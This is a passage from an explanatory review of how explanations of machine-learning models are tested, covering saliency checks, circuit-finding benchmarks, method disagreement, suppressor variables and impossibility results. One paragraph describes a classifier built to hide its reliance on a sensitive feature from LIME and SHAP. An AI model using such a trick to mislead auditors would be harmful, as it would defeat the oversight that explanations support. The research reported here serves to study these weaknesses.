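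Later experiments confirmed some of this but weakened the case against guided backpropagation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found that methods which leave the gradient calculation unmodified respond to scrambling. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images. Its pictures contained several objects, and one network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object for each network, and both produced visibly different maps for a random network, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method on these tasks. When a picture has a single object in the middle, any sensible map will highlight that object, so similar maps are weaker evidence against a method than they first appeared.

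Researchers still use the scrambling test, and sometimes claim too much for it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that scrambling its image classifier changed the saliency maps substantially, and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test can't support that conclusion, because a method that coloured pixels at random, using the network's parameters as the seed, would also produce a completely different map after scrambling. Adebayo and colleagues presented their tests more modestly, as a way to rule out methods for certain tasks.

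### Small changes to the input

Stability tests change an input slightly and check whether the explanation stays similar. Suppose two applicants differ only in their debt ratios, 0.42 and 0.43, and receive nearly the same score. If one applicant's letter gives young accounts as the reason and the other's gives late payments, at least one letter is probably wrong. Pinto and Paquette therefore treat stability as a prerequisite for faithfulness.

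*Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a textbook chapter, adds the qualification that the explanation may change sharply if the prediction does. A model might treat applicants very differently on either side of a certain debt ratio, and a faithful explanation would then have to change at that point. The chapter also notes that some instability comes from the explanation method itself. LIME, for instance, builds its weighted sum from randomly sampled variations of the input, so it can produce two different explanations for the same application. Running it several times on one input would separate this randomness from the effect of changing the debt ratio.

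A useless explanation can easily score high on stability. If every refusal letter gives the debt ratio as the reason, the explanation is perfectly stable, but it is false for the applicant with young accounts.

The same chapter distinguishes stability from consistency, which is how similar the explanations of different models are when the models make similar predictions. It is unclear whether consistency is desirable. Two credit models can agree on nearly every applicant while one relies on late payments and the other on debt, so faithful explanations of them should differ.

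### Planting the right answer

Nobody knows the true explanation of a real model's prediction in advance, so researchers sometimes build test cases where the explanation is known. Dembinsky and colleagues found that this approach had the most references, with 119 for tests on datasets with a known or annotated answer, compared with 75 for removal tests guided by an explanation. These figures count proposals of a metric or a variant, so they don't measure how often people use each one.

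This family includes both strong and weak tests. Many of them define the "right answer" as a region or phrase that a person marked as relevant, so they again risk measuring plausibility. If a network identifies birds by the branches behind them, an accurate saliency map will highlight the branches and score poorly because the person marked the bird. The survey also warns that a method can score well by always pointing at the centre of the image, where photographers tend to put the subject.

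Artificial data is better because the researcher decides which features determine the label. Even then, the model may not learn the intended rule. If the bank invented applicants whose repayment depended only on debt, but those with high debts also happened to have new accounts, a model could predict well from account age alone. An explanation of that model that cited account age would be faithful, but the test would count it as wrong.

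Using a model with a known rule avoids this. The bank could write a program that refuses everyone with a debt ratio above 0.4 and ignores the other three inputs, then check whether an explanation method attributes the decisions entirely to the debt ratio. Dembinsky and colleagues list 12 references for tests on models that can be inspected in this way. A method that passes on such a simple program may still fail on a large network, but failing on the simple program would be a strong reason to doubt the method.

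A rule can also be planted to mislead explanation methods. Hsia and colleagues describe an experiment by Slack and colleagues, who designed a classifier that relied on a sensitive feature but hid this from LIME and from SHAP, another popular attribution method. Both methods query the model with altered inputs, which often look unlike real cases. The classifier exploited this difference so that the sensitive feature no longer ranked as the most important.

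## How do you test an explanation of a model's internal workings?

LIME and SHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs, which is why a rigged classifier could fool them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead examine the model's internals to find the parts that produce a behaviour. They mostly study transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer is a stack of layers with two main kinds of component: attention heads, which move information between words, and MLPs, which process the information at each word. A component's output for a particular input is called its activation.

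GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, with 32,491 connections by one common counting method. Researchers often explain a behaviour of the model by proposing a circuit, a subset of these components and connections that supposedly produces that behaviour.

### Finding a circuit by swapping activations

Suppose somebody wants to know how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The answer is "Mary", and even small models usually get this right. Researchers call the task indirect object identification. They look for the responsible components by activation patching:

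1. Run the model on the sentence and measure how strongly it prefers "Mary" to "John". The usual measure is the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model gives to possible next words.
2. Run it on a similar sentence with the opposite answer, such as one where Mary gives John the apple, and save every activation.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one. Later components recompute as usual.
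4. Measure how far the preference for "Mary" falls.
5. Repeat this for every component and many pairs of sentences, then rank the components by their average effect.

Patching a component from the alternative sentence into the original one shows how much the behaviour depends on that component. Patching in the other direction shows how much of the behaviour the component can restore by itself.

The highest-ranked components form the proposed circuit. To test it, researchers leave the circuit alone and patch everything else. If m is the preference for the right answer, then

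faithfulness = (m(circuit intact) − m(everything patched)) / (m(full model) − m(everything patched))

Suppose the preference is 4 for the full model, −2 with everything patched and 2.5 with only the circuit intact. Faithfulness is then (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.75. A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the model's average preference. The test resembles sufficiency for the cited words in a film review, except that it substitutes activations from real sentences instead of leaving gaps in the text. Even so, the model would probably never produce that combination of activations by itself.

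Patching one component at a time can also rank components' importance wrongly, because some act as backups for others. GPT-2 small has a group of "name mover" heads for this task and another group that takes over when the name movers are disabled. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups, which suggests that the backups matter more. When they held components downstream of the patch at their normal values so that these could not compensate, the effects became 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

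Backup components also allow a circuit to pass the faithfulness test even when the model can do the task without it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore patch the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears, then subtract the average damage to other tasks. They tested a common method called EAP-IG on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. On four of five tasks, removing the heads it found disrupted the intended task about as much as removing those found by the best methods. But on three of the five, the score was negative after the subtraction, which means that removing the heads damaged other tasks more on average than the intended one, so those heads are a poor explanation of the intended task.

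### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Since 2025, researchers have been able to compare circuit-finding methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). It covers four models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The tasks are name completion, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB. Entrants submitted circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and the organisers tested them on private examples.

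MIB has two scores, both based on how faithfulness changes as the circuit grows. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve (higher is better), and CMD is the area between the curve and 1 (lower is better). A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.5 favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which improves CPR but worsens CMD. Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find components that help the model perform well, and CMD to explain what the model does.

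Three teams entered the circuit competition with eight methods. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods and got a CPR of 2.43 on name completion in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team noticed that a connection's estimated effect could be positive in some samples of the data and negative in others, so it discarded these unstable connections. Its circuits had a CMD of 0.01 to 0.04 on name completion, where random circuits scored about 0.7. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama, the team scored 0.45, much worse than the 0.09 of a simpler, older method. On the harder science questions, the best reported CMD was 0.18.

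*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) then introduced MAttr, a method that learns a ranking of components by gradient descent, the kind of procedure used to train neural networks. In September 2026, MAttr led the official leaderboard by a wide margin, with an average CPR of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score 1, so this result doesn't necessarily show enormous progress. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits often preferred the right answer several times more strongly than the model did. This can happen because patching everything outside the circuit also removes components that favour the wrong answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit, that it mostly rewards large circuits, and that even a random ranking earns about 0.25 because a large enough circuit includes everything.

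MAttr ranks first on CPR but does badly on CMD. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested circuits that MAttr's developers had released, and added up 1 − CMD over 12 combinations of model and task. Their own method scored 9.1 out of a possible 12 and MAttr scored 1.0, which means MAttr's average CMD was about 0.92, worse than random circuits usually get. They have an interest in the comparison, and they tested rankings of whole components, whereas the leaderboard entry ranks connections. MAttr was also trained to maximise the preference for the right answer, so it is unsurprising that its circuits overshot the full model's preference. Still, CMD is the more relevant score for explaining the model, and a first place on CPR is little indication of how a method will do on CMD.

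Other methods do better on CMD. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that one of them, RelP, scored best on three of five Llama tasks and second best on the other two, compared with the benchmark's original results. But CMD weights the difference between circuit sizes of 50% and 51% the same as that between 1% and 2%, though people usually want small circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for this research, recommends reporting several measures separately because they may not agree.

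### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

A benchmark score describes a circuit's behaviour on one kind of prompt. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard for claims about a model's internals, arguing that they should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong. For example, Kissane and colleagues studied a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a small number of active features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The feature seemed to represent the model's refusal of harmful requests. They had identified it on text formatted as chat, and it did not carry over to ordinary web text. This was evidence against the falsifiable claim that the feature represents refusal in general.

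Lee and colleagues illustrate reproducibility with a hypothetical model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. A researcher finds a neuron that determines the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data was a man and every man was a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". The first reading suggests that the model infers gender from profession, while the second doesn't imply any bias. A reproducible interpretation would also hold on text about female doctors or men who aren't doctors. They later concede that both readings might count as reproducible, and that only their different predictions about new inputs can decide between them. For instance, a sentence about a male nurse should activate the neuron if it represents "male" but not if it represents "doctor".

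In their hypothetical example of a predictive claim, nobody has yet noticed gender bias in translation. A researcher examines the model's activations and finds that it represents professions and genders in entangled ways. She predicts that it will struggle to translate sentences about female doctors, and writes test sentences to check. If the translations are fine, her interpretation was wrong. They admit that a researcher would have to choose a specific measure of entanglement for such a prediction to mean much.

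Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods and conclude that none meets all three standards. Probing, which trains a small classifier to detect a concept in the activations, comes closest, with a yes for reproducibility and a maybe for the other two. These ratings are judgements rather than experimental results, and they don't cover circuits. Patching can refute claims about circuits, so those claims are falsifiable, but their reproducibility is more doubtful.

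### Several circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that the field's own criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation. Two analysts can follow the same rules and find different circuits that both meet those criteria.

Their main example is a network trained on XOR, a function of two inputs that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for a computer to try every circuit. The researchers ran each circuit on its own, and 85 of them got every answer right. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

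The interpretations can differ in substance. XOR can mean "at least one input is 1, but not both", or "the first is 1 and the second is not, or the reverse". Both rules always give the same output, but they go through different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They chose two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if changing them had the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

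Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

Whether this matters depends on what the analyst claims. Someone who wants to predict or control a model can use any circuit that works, and Méloux and colleagues take this pragmatic view seriously. They compare it to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. The claim that certain neurons are enough to produce XOR can also be true of all 85 circuits at once. But the tests can't support the stronger claim that the network computes XOR by one particular sequence of gates,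 because they can't show that this sequence is the right one.

The evidence comes almost entirely from toy networks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers, but those layers contained only ten neurons, so the result is weak evidence about language models. They reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

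### How much the analyst's settings matter

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examines the problem in a small but real language model, GPT-2 small, using the name-completion task. It is a single-author preprint. Mahale preregistered the study, committing to a timestamped analysis plan before the main experiment.

He varied seven choices that an analyst has to make:

- the objective used to score connections;
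- the method of replacing activations;
- the source of the replacement activations;
- the metric for judging the circuit;
- the cutoff that a circuit must reach;
- the wording of the prompts;
- the random seed, which selected the sample of prompts.

Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim, modelled on the technical documentation that EU law requires for some AI systems. Each claim specified which layers dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed over many components.

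Mahale planned 18,480 combinations of settings, but one of the seven scoring objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those (52.3%), no circuit reached the cutoff, so only 7,561 combinations produced a claim. Comprehensiveness, adapted here from words to circuits, lost 0.3% of its runs, while sufficiency lost 77.9%, so comprehensiveness supplied 52% of the claims instead of the planned 25%. He disclosed this imbalance before the main run, but the headline results still reflect it.

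His main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two different combinations of settings, picked at random, lead to different claims. If N combinations produce claims and n_c of them produce claim c, then

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose four analysts study the same model. Two attribute its behaviour to the early layers, one to the middle layers and one to the late layers. Then

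F = 1 − (2×1 + 1×0 + 1×0) / (4×3) = 1 − 2/12 = 5/6

The four analysts make six pairs, and only one of those pairs agrees.

The flip rate in the study was 73.2%. With nine different claims, it could not have been much higher than 88.9%. The most common claim, from 41.1% of the combinations, was that the behaviour depended on a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that it depended on a sparse circuit in the late layers. Comparing only combinations with the same option for a given choice changes the flip rate as follows.

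| Held fixed | Flip rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Method of replacing activations | 70.1% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Size of the circuit | 27.5% |

The metric matters most of the seven choices, but analysts who agreed on it would still usually disagree about the claim. Holding the circuit's size fixed makes by far the largest difference, though size is a result of the seven choices and not one of them. A third of the circuits had 10 connections, and more than a third had at least 5,000. The two most common claims may each be accurate about their own circuit, since one describes a handful of connections and the other describes thousands, so Mahale's view that they contradict each other seems too strong.

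Even so, the average flip rate of 27.5% is above the 20% threshold he had set in advance. Circuits with at least 5,000 connections always led to the same claim, but the flip rate was between 34% and 58% at each smaller size.

### Comparing the circuits with random ones

Random circuits are a useful baseline if they are the same size as the discovered circuits. When Mahale pooled all sizes, random circuits had a flip rate of 67.7%, which made the discovered circuits look less stable than random ones. This comparison was misleading because random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touch every component in the model, so they always lead to the same claim. At equal size, the discovered circuits had a flip rate of 27.5% and the random ones 42.3%. The discovery methods therefore find something real about the model. Their advantage came from circuits with up to 200 connections; between 500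 and 2,000 connections, the random circuits still flipped less.

A more serious objection is that different circuits may do the same thing. Mahale cites Bayat Makou and colleagues, who found that circuits with different structures could implement the same computation. In that case, the flip rate would mostly show which of several equivalent circuits an analyst happened to find.

He tested this by recording which examples each circuit got right. On average, two circuits agreed on 60.3% of them, but two circuits that each got 70% right and made unrelated mistakes would agree on 58% by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The circuits scored 0.015, so they were not interchangeable.

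This answers the objection but changes what the study is evidence for. Circuits that all reproduced the model's behaviour accurately would have agreed with one another, but the smallest ones got only about half of the examples right, on a task that small language models do well. Many of the claims therefore came from defensible settings that produced poor circuits, which is a different problem from finding 85 perfect circuits for XOR. The more accurate circuits are weaker evidence about equivalence, because at 95% accuracy there are few mistakes to compare.

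Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so when he published. Until somebody does, the exact percentages apply to one model and one task. The practical difficulty is probably more general. He cites Lan and colleagues, who describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third that found both partly correct but impossible to compare.

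### What an analyst must record

To repeat a circuit analysis, another person needs the exact model, the prompts and their alternatives, the seven choices above, and the software version. The analyst should also state whether the circuit consists of components or connections, and how she turned it into a claim in words. The analysis doesn't require activations saved while the model was in use, because running the stored model produces new ones.

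An analyst should also keep a record of her failures. A reader who saw only the 7,561 claims would not know that more than half of the working combinations had produced nothing, or that one metric had supplied most of the rest. Mahale kept a dated, append-only file of every departure from his plan, and noted whether he made each change before or after seeing the result it affected. Without a record like this, an analyst could try many settings and report only the circuit she liked.

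He also proposes that analysts list every setting a competent colleague could defend, run the analysis with each one, and report how many support the most common claim. He would accept that claim only if the share of settings supporting it met a threshold fixed in advance, between 80% and 95%. In his own analysis, 41.1% of settings supported the most common claim.

These records make a result repeatable, but a repeatable result can still be wrong. Suppose the bank asks two analysts how its letter-writing model chooses a reason for a refusal. One attributes the choice to the early layers and the other to the late layers, and both keep perfect records. Each can rerun the other's analysis and get the same answer. They can then find out which setting caused the disagreement, but they can't determine from the records which setting gives the right answer. Even if they agreed, they could both have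 made the same mistake. In GPT-2 small, for example, two analysts who each patched one group of heads at a time would both rank the backups above the name movers, however careful their records were.

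## Can passing these tests show that an explanation is correct?

A person can check whether a model has labelled a photograph correctly by looking at the photograph. Explanations are harder to check because, according to *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, real-world data has no ground truth for them.

The bank can run its credit model on any application and read every parameter, but it still has to decide which of these facts an explanation should report. Someone who asks "why 0.41?" may want to know what would have raised the score, how this applicant differs from the average one, or why borrowers like her default. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of ground truth. The term can refer to the process that generated the data, where certain features really are responsible for the outcome, or to the model's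 own behaviour. In the second sense, a correct explanation gives the features that influenced the prediction, even if the model relied on a spurious correlation. Many disputes about whether explanations are correct arise from this difference in meaning.

### How often explanation methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies about their use of feature attributions. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. One data scientist had seen two explanations disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted towards or against a loan denial. The interviewees didn't mind differences in the scores themselves, because nearly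 all of them thought scores from different methods weren't comparable.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Suppose two methods explain the refused application as follows.

| Rank | First method | Second method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Debt ratio (−) | Debt ratio (−) |
| 2 | Account age (−) | Late payments (−) |
| 3 | Late payments (−) | Account age (+) |

Both methods returned the same three features, so feature agreement is 3/3. Only the debt ratio has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Two of the three features have the same sign in both, so sign agreement is 2/3.

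The researchers then compared six popular methods on four datasets. One model was a neural network that predicted a defendant's risk of reoffending from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but it could not have fallen below 0.6, because any two lists of the top five features out of seven must share at least three. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, whereas integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

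In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between methods is informative only when they are meant to calculate the same quantity. Suppose the bank's model subtracts 0.2 from an applicant's raw score for every late payment, and this applicant has two late payments, which is the average number. A gradient measures sensitivity, so it gives late payments a score of −0.2. SHAP measures how far the feature moved this applicant's score from the average score, so it gives −0.2 × (2 − 2) = 0. Both are correct because they measure different quantities. Krishna and colleagues' results on tables of data fit this account. Gradients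 agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, and integrated gradients agreed with another method that multiplies gradients by the input. Pairs with one method from each group disagreed strongly.

A loan officer who sees both results labelled "importance" will still be confused. This account also doesn't explain every disagreement. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced the exact values of a numerical feature with ranges, such as "30 to 40" for an age. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in up to 94% the SHAP scores changed substantially while the class stayed the same. Mostly the size of the scores changed, and the most important feature usually remained the same. Running LIME twice on the same case changed its ranking of features more than using ranges did.

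Agreement between methods also does not show that an explanation is correct. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that two methods can agree without either being faithful to the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This might make explanations easier to use, but agreement would then be poor evidence of correctness, because the developer had trained the model to produce it.

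### An input that matters only to the model

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that popular methods fail even when everyone can see exactly what the model does. With one sign flipped to make it easier to follow, one of their examples has a target s and two inputs:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Here d is a nuisance that has nothing to do with s. The best linear model is x₁ − x₂, which equals s exactly.

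Weighing flour in a bowl is an example. The target is the weight of the flour, x₁ is the scale's reading with the flour in the bowl, and x₂ is the weight of the empty bowl. If the reading is 700 g and the bowl weighs 200 g, there are 500 g of flour. Knowing only the bowl's weight doesn't help predict the amount of flour, but the model's coefficients for x₁ and x₂ are equal in size. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor, because the model uses it to remove noise from another input.

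Now suppose that the average bowl weighs 300 g and the average amount of flour is 500 g, so the average reading is 800 g. For a linear model, the usual form of SHAP multiplies each input's weight by its distance from the average:

reading: 1 × (700 − 800) = −100
bowl: −1 × (200 − 300) = +100

The explanation attributes 100 g of the estimate to the bowl's weight. If a tester replaces that weight with the average, the estimate falls from 500 g to an incorrect 400 g. A model retrained without the bowl's weight would also do worse. A method that gives the bowl a high score will therefore look faithful in removal tests.

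Haufe and colleagues think a feature's score should be non-zero only if the feature is statistically associated with the target, a requirement they call the statistical association property. A non-zero score for the bowl violates it. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how popular methods behave on a similar problem with two correlated inputs and found that most gave the suppressor a non-zero score.

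Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees that age was important to the model may distrust a sound model, or wrongly conclude that age affects the risk of the disease. Similarly, if a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex, the weight alone doesn't show whether the model is exploiting sex or removing its influence from another input.

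One reply is that the bowl's score accurately describes the model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, not how the world works. By that standard, an explanation that left out the bowl would be faulty. The bowl is also uninformative only on its own. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier paper that supports Haufe's position, acknowledges that a suppressor depends on the target once the other input is known. It also says that the practical effect of suppressors is hard to estimate.

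The two sides mean different things by "changing an input". If a cook uses a heavier bowl, the reading and the bowl's weight rise together and the estimate stays the same. If she types in a higher bowl weight without changing the reading, the estimate falls. Haufe and colleagues care about the first kind of change because they want explanations to help with scientific discovery or choosing a treatment. Someone debugging the model may care more about the second.

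The reply seems right for explanations that make claims only about the model, and the bowl's score can be part of a valid one. But people usually draw conclusions about the world as well. If the bank tells an applicant that young accounts lowered her score, she may conclude that waiting will make her a safer borrower, when it might only raise her score. Even a model as simple as x₁ − x₂ has this problem. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its training data are distributed or where they came from.

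Some methods, such as Pattern, reject suppressors. Pattern relates a fitted linear model's output to each input separately. The estimated amount of flour is unrelated to the weight of the bowl, so the bowl scores zero. But the model still needs the bowl's weight, so a cook who left out the inputs that scored zero would get the wrong amount of flour.

### The impossibility theorem

Even an attribution that is accurate about the model may not support the conclusions that people draw from it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a strong version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem applies to methods with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have:

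- A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output on the background data, the reference examples with which the method compares the input.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is just a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone. It gives an applicant who earns $40,000 a score of 0.41, and the background data consist of one person who earns $20,000 and scores 0.31. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to be 0.41 − 0.31 = +0.10. The applicant would naturally infer that earning a little more would raise her score. But two models could both give these scores even if, at $40,000, the score rises with income in one and falls in the other. The attribution is +0.10 for both, so she can't tell from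 it which model she faces.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user wants to decide from a feature's attribution whether the model rises or falls near a particular input. Let specificity be the probability that she correctly says "rises", and sensitivity the probability that she correctly says "falls", each in the worst case over the possible models. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The same result holds for any two local behaviours the user might want to tell apart, such as responding to a feature and not responding to it at all.

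The theorem requires two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the input, and the background data must include values outside the range the user is asking about. One training example outside that range can be enough. Second, the model family must be flexible enough to behave in either way near the input and vary freely elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this, but linear models don't.

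Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because training might rarely produce the awkward models the proof relies on. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of moving a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at identifying which features the output was sensitive to. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

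The +0.10 correctly describes the difference between the applicant and the background example, but the theorem limits what a user can infer from it. Attributions can still identify a linear model correctly, and a gradient reliably describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. The best option is to define the question precisely and query the model directly. If the applicant wants to know whether another $2,000 of income would help, the bank can change that input and run the model again.

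*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims a different limit, on rankings of inputs across models. When two inputs are closely correlated, equally accurate models may rely on different ones. A ranking that stays the same for all these models must then be wrong about some of them, unless it leaves the two inputs unranked. Software has checked the proof, but it can't determine whether a ranking should stay the same across models. Someone explaining one stored model can drop that requirement. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) likewise finds that SHAP can give different attributions for models whose predictions match, which isn't an error if the models work differently.

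### Is interpretability the wrong target?

If explanations are this hard to verify, perhaps it would be better to test directly for what we want from them. Maya Krishnan argues for something like this in *Against Interpretability*. According to Andrea Pederferri's summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Krishnan thinks the concept of interpretability is neither clear nor technically implementable, and that people mostly want it as a means to other goals, such as fairness. She wants researchers to focus on those goals and use whatever tools achieve them.

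The argument is strongest when someone can measure the goal directly. A regulator who suspects the bank of discrimination can compare its approval and error rates across groups. Relying on an explanation instead would be indirect and risky, because a score of zero for a sensitive feature doesn't show that a model is fair. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that even when people can read a model directly, interpretability provides "clarity, not a guarantee", because knowing exactly how a model handles its inputs isn't enough to certify that it is fair.

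Insisting on interpretability could also lead to deaths. *Stop comparing spells*, which defends interpretable models in medicine, imagines two models that predict cardiac arrest. One uses five variables that doctors understand and catches 75% of cases. The other combines hundreds of variables in ways that nobody fully understands and catches 85%, or 100 more out of every 1,000 cases. *Stop comparing spells* replies that such gaps often exist because nobody has invested enough in the interpretable model. That may be true, but a hospital choosing between the two models today would still miss more cases with the interpretable one.

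A better reply is that people can only test for problems they have thought of. Doshi-Velez and Kim, writing before Krishnan, argue that testers can almost never list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and that even a developer who protects certain groups may overlook other biases. In their example, people noticed only afterwards that word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, had picked up gender biases from text. Madsen and colleagues take a middle position. They think that fairness metrics may deal with some ethical concerns, such as discrimination, but that it is nearly impossible to test a model fully in the setting where people will use it.

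Suppose the bank has compared its approval rates by sex and race and found nothing wrong. Its model might still treat recent immigrants badly, because all their accounts are new. Someone who saw how heavily the model weighed account age might think to ask about immigrants, and the bank could then test this directly by comparing immigrants' scores with how often they repay. An explanation used only to suggest what to test needn't be perfectly faithful, although a misleading one could lead the bank to think there was nothing to look for.

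Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, accepts Krishnan's framing but not the conclusion that opacity is harmless. He argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it may prevent the models from working reliably in new settings or doctors from making good decisions with them. A hospital could study both the models' reliability and the doctors' decisions directly, at least in part.

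Other goals are harder to meet without explanations. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) lists autonomy, procedural fairness and public accountability among people's reasons for wanting interpretability. An applicant refused by a bank may want to know which facts counted against her, and she can't learn that from statistics about the bank's other customers. Krishnan's argument is therefore convincing about certifying a model as fair or accurate, but much less convincing about giving a person the reason for a decision.

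### Proposals for defining correctness

Several recent papers argue that researchers should define a correct explanation before they build methods to produce one. Haufe and colleagues complain that LIME's developers never defined which features it should highlight, so "important" came to mean whatever LIME highlighted. They propose that researchers first find out what users need to know, then state it as a formal problem and design a method to solve it. Researchers would then analyse the method mathematically and test it on data with known answers, leaving secondary qualities such as robustness until last.

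*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) suggests that few explainability papers formally define what their explanations are meant to achieve. The researchers used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% gave such a definition, although 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. These percentages are approximate, since the researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers and agreed with 88% of them. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 15 of whom said they had trouble knowing how to check an explanation's quality. About three quarters of respondents still found explanations moderately or significantly helpful, though people who didn't may have been less likely to respond.

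One objection is that deep learning also succeeded before anyone had a good theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see their models' predictions improving, whereas explainability has no measure of progress that clear. This reply seems right, because someone can easily raise a faithfulness score without improving the explanation.

In *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) argues that ground truth exists in the form of a causal model, which is a set of equations stating how each variable depends on its causes. He defines an answer as correct if it matches what the true causal model implies, including what would have happened had some variable been different. He proves that having this model is enough to answer every question in his classification of explanations. The proof shows less than it seems to, because he has already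 defined a correct answer as whatever the true model implies.

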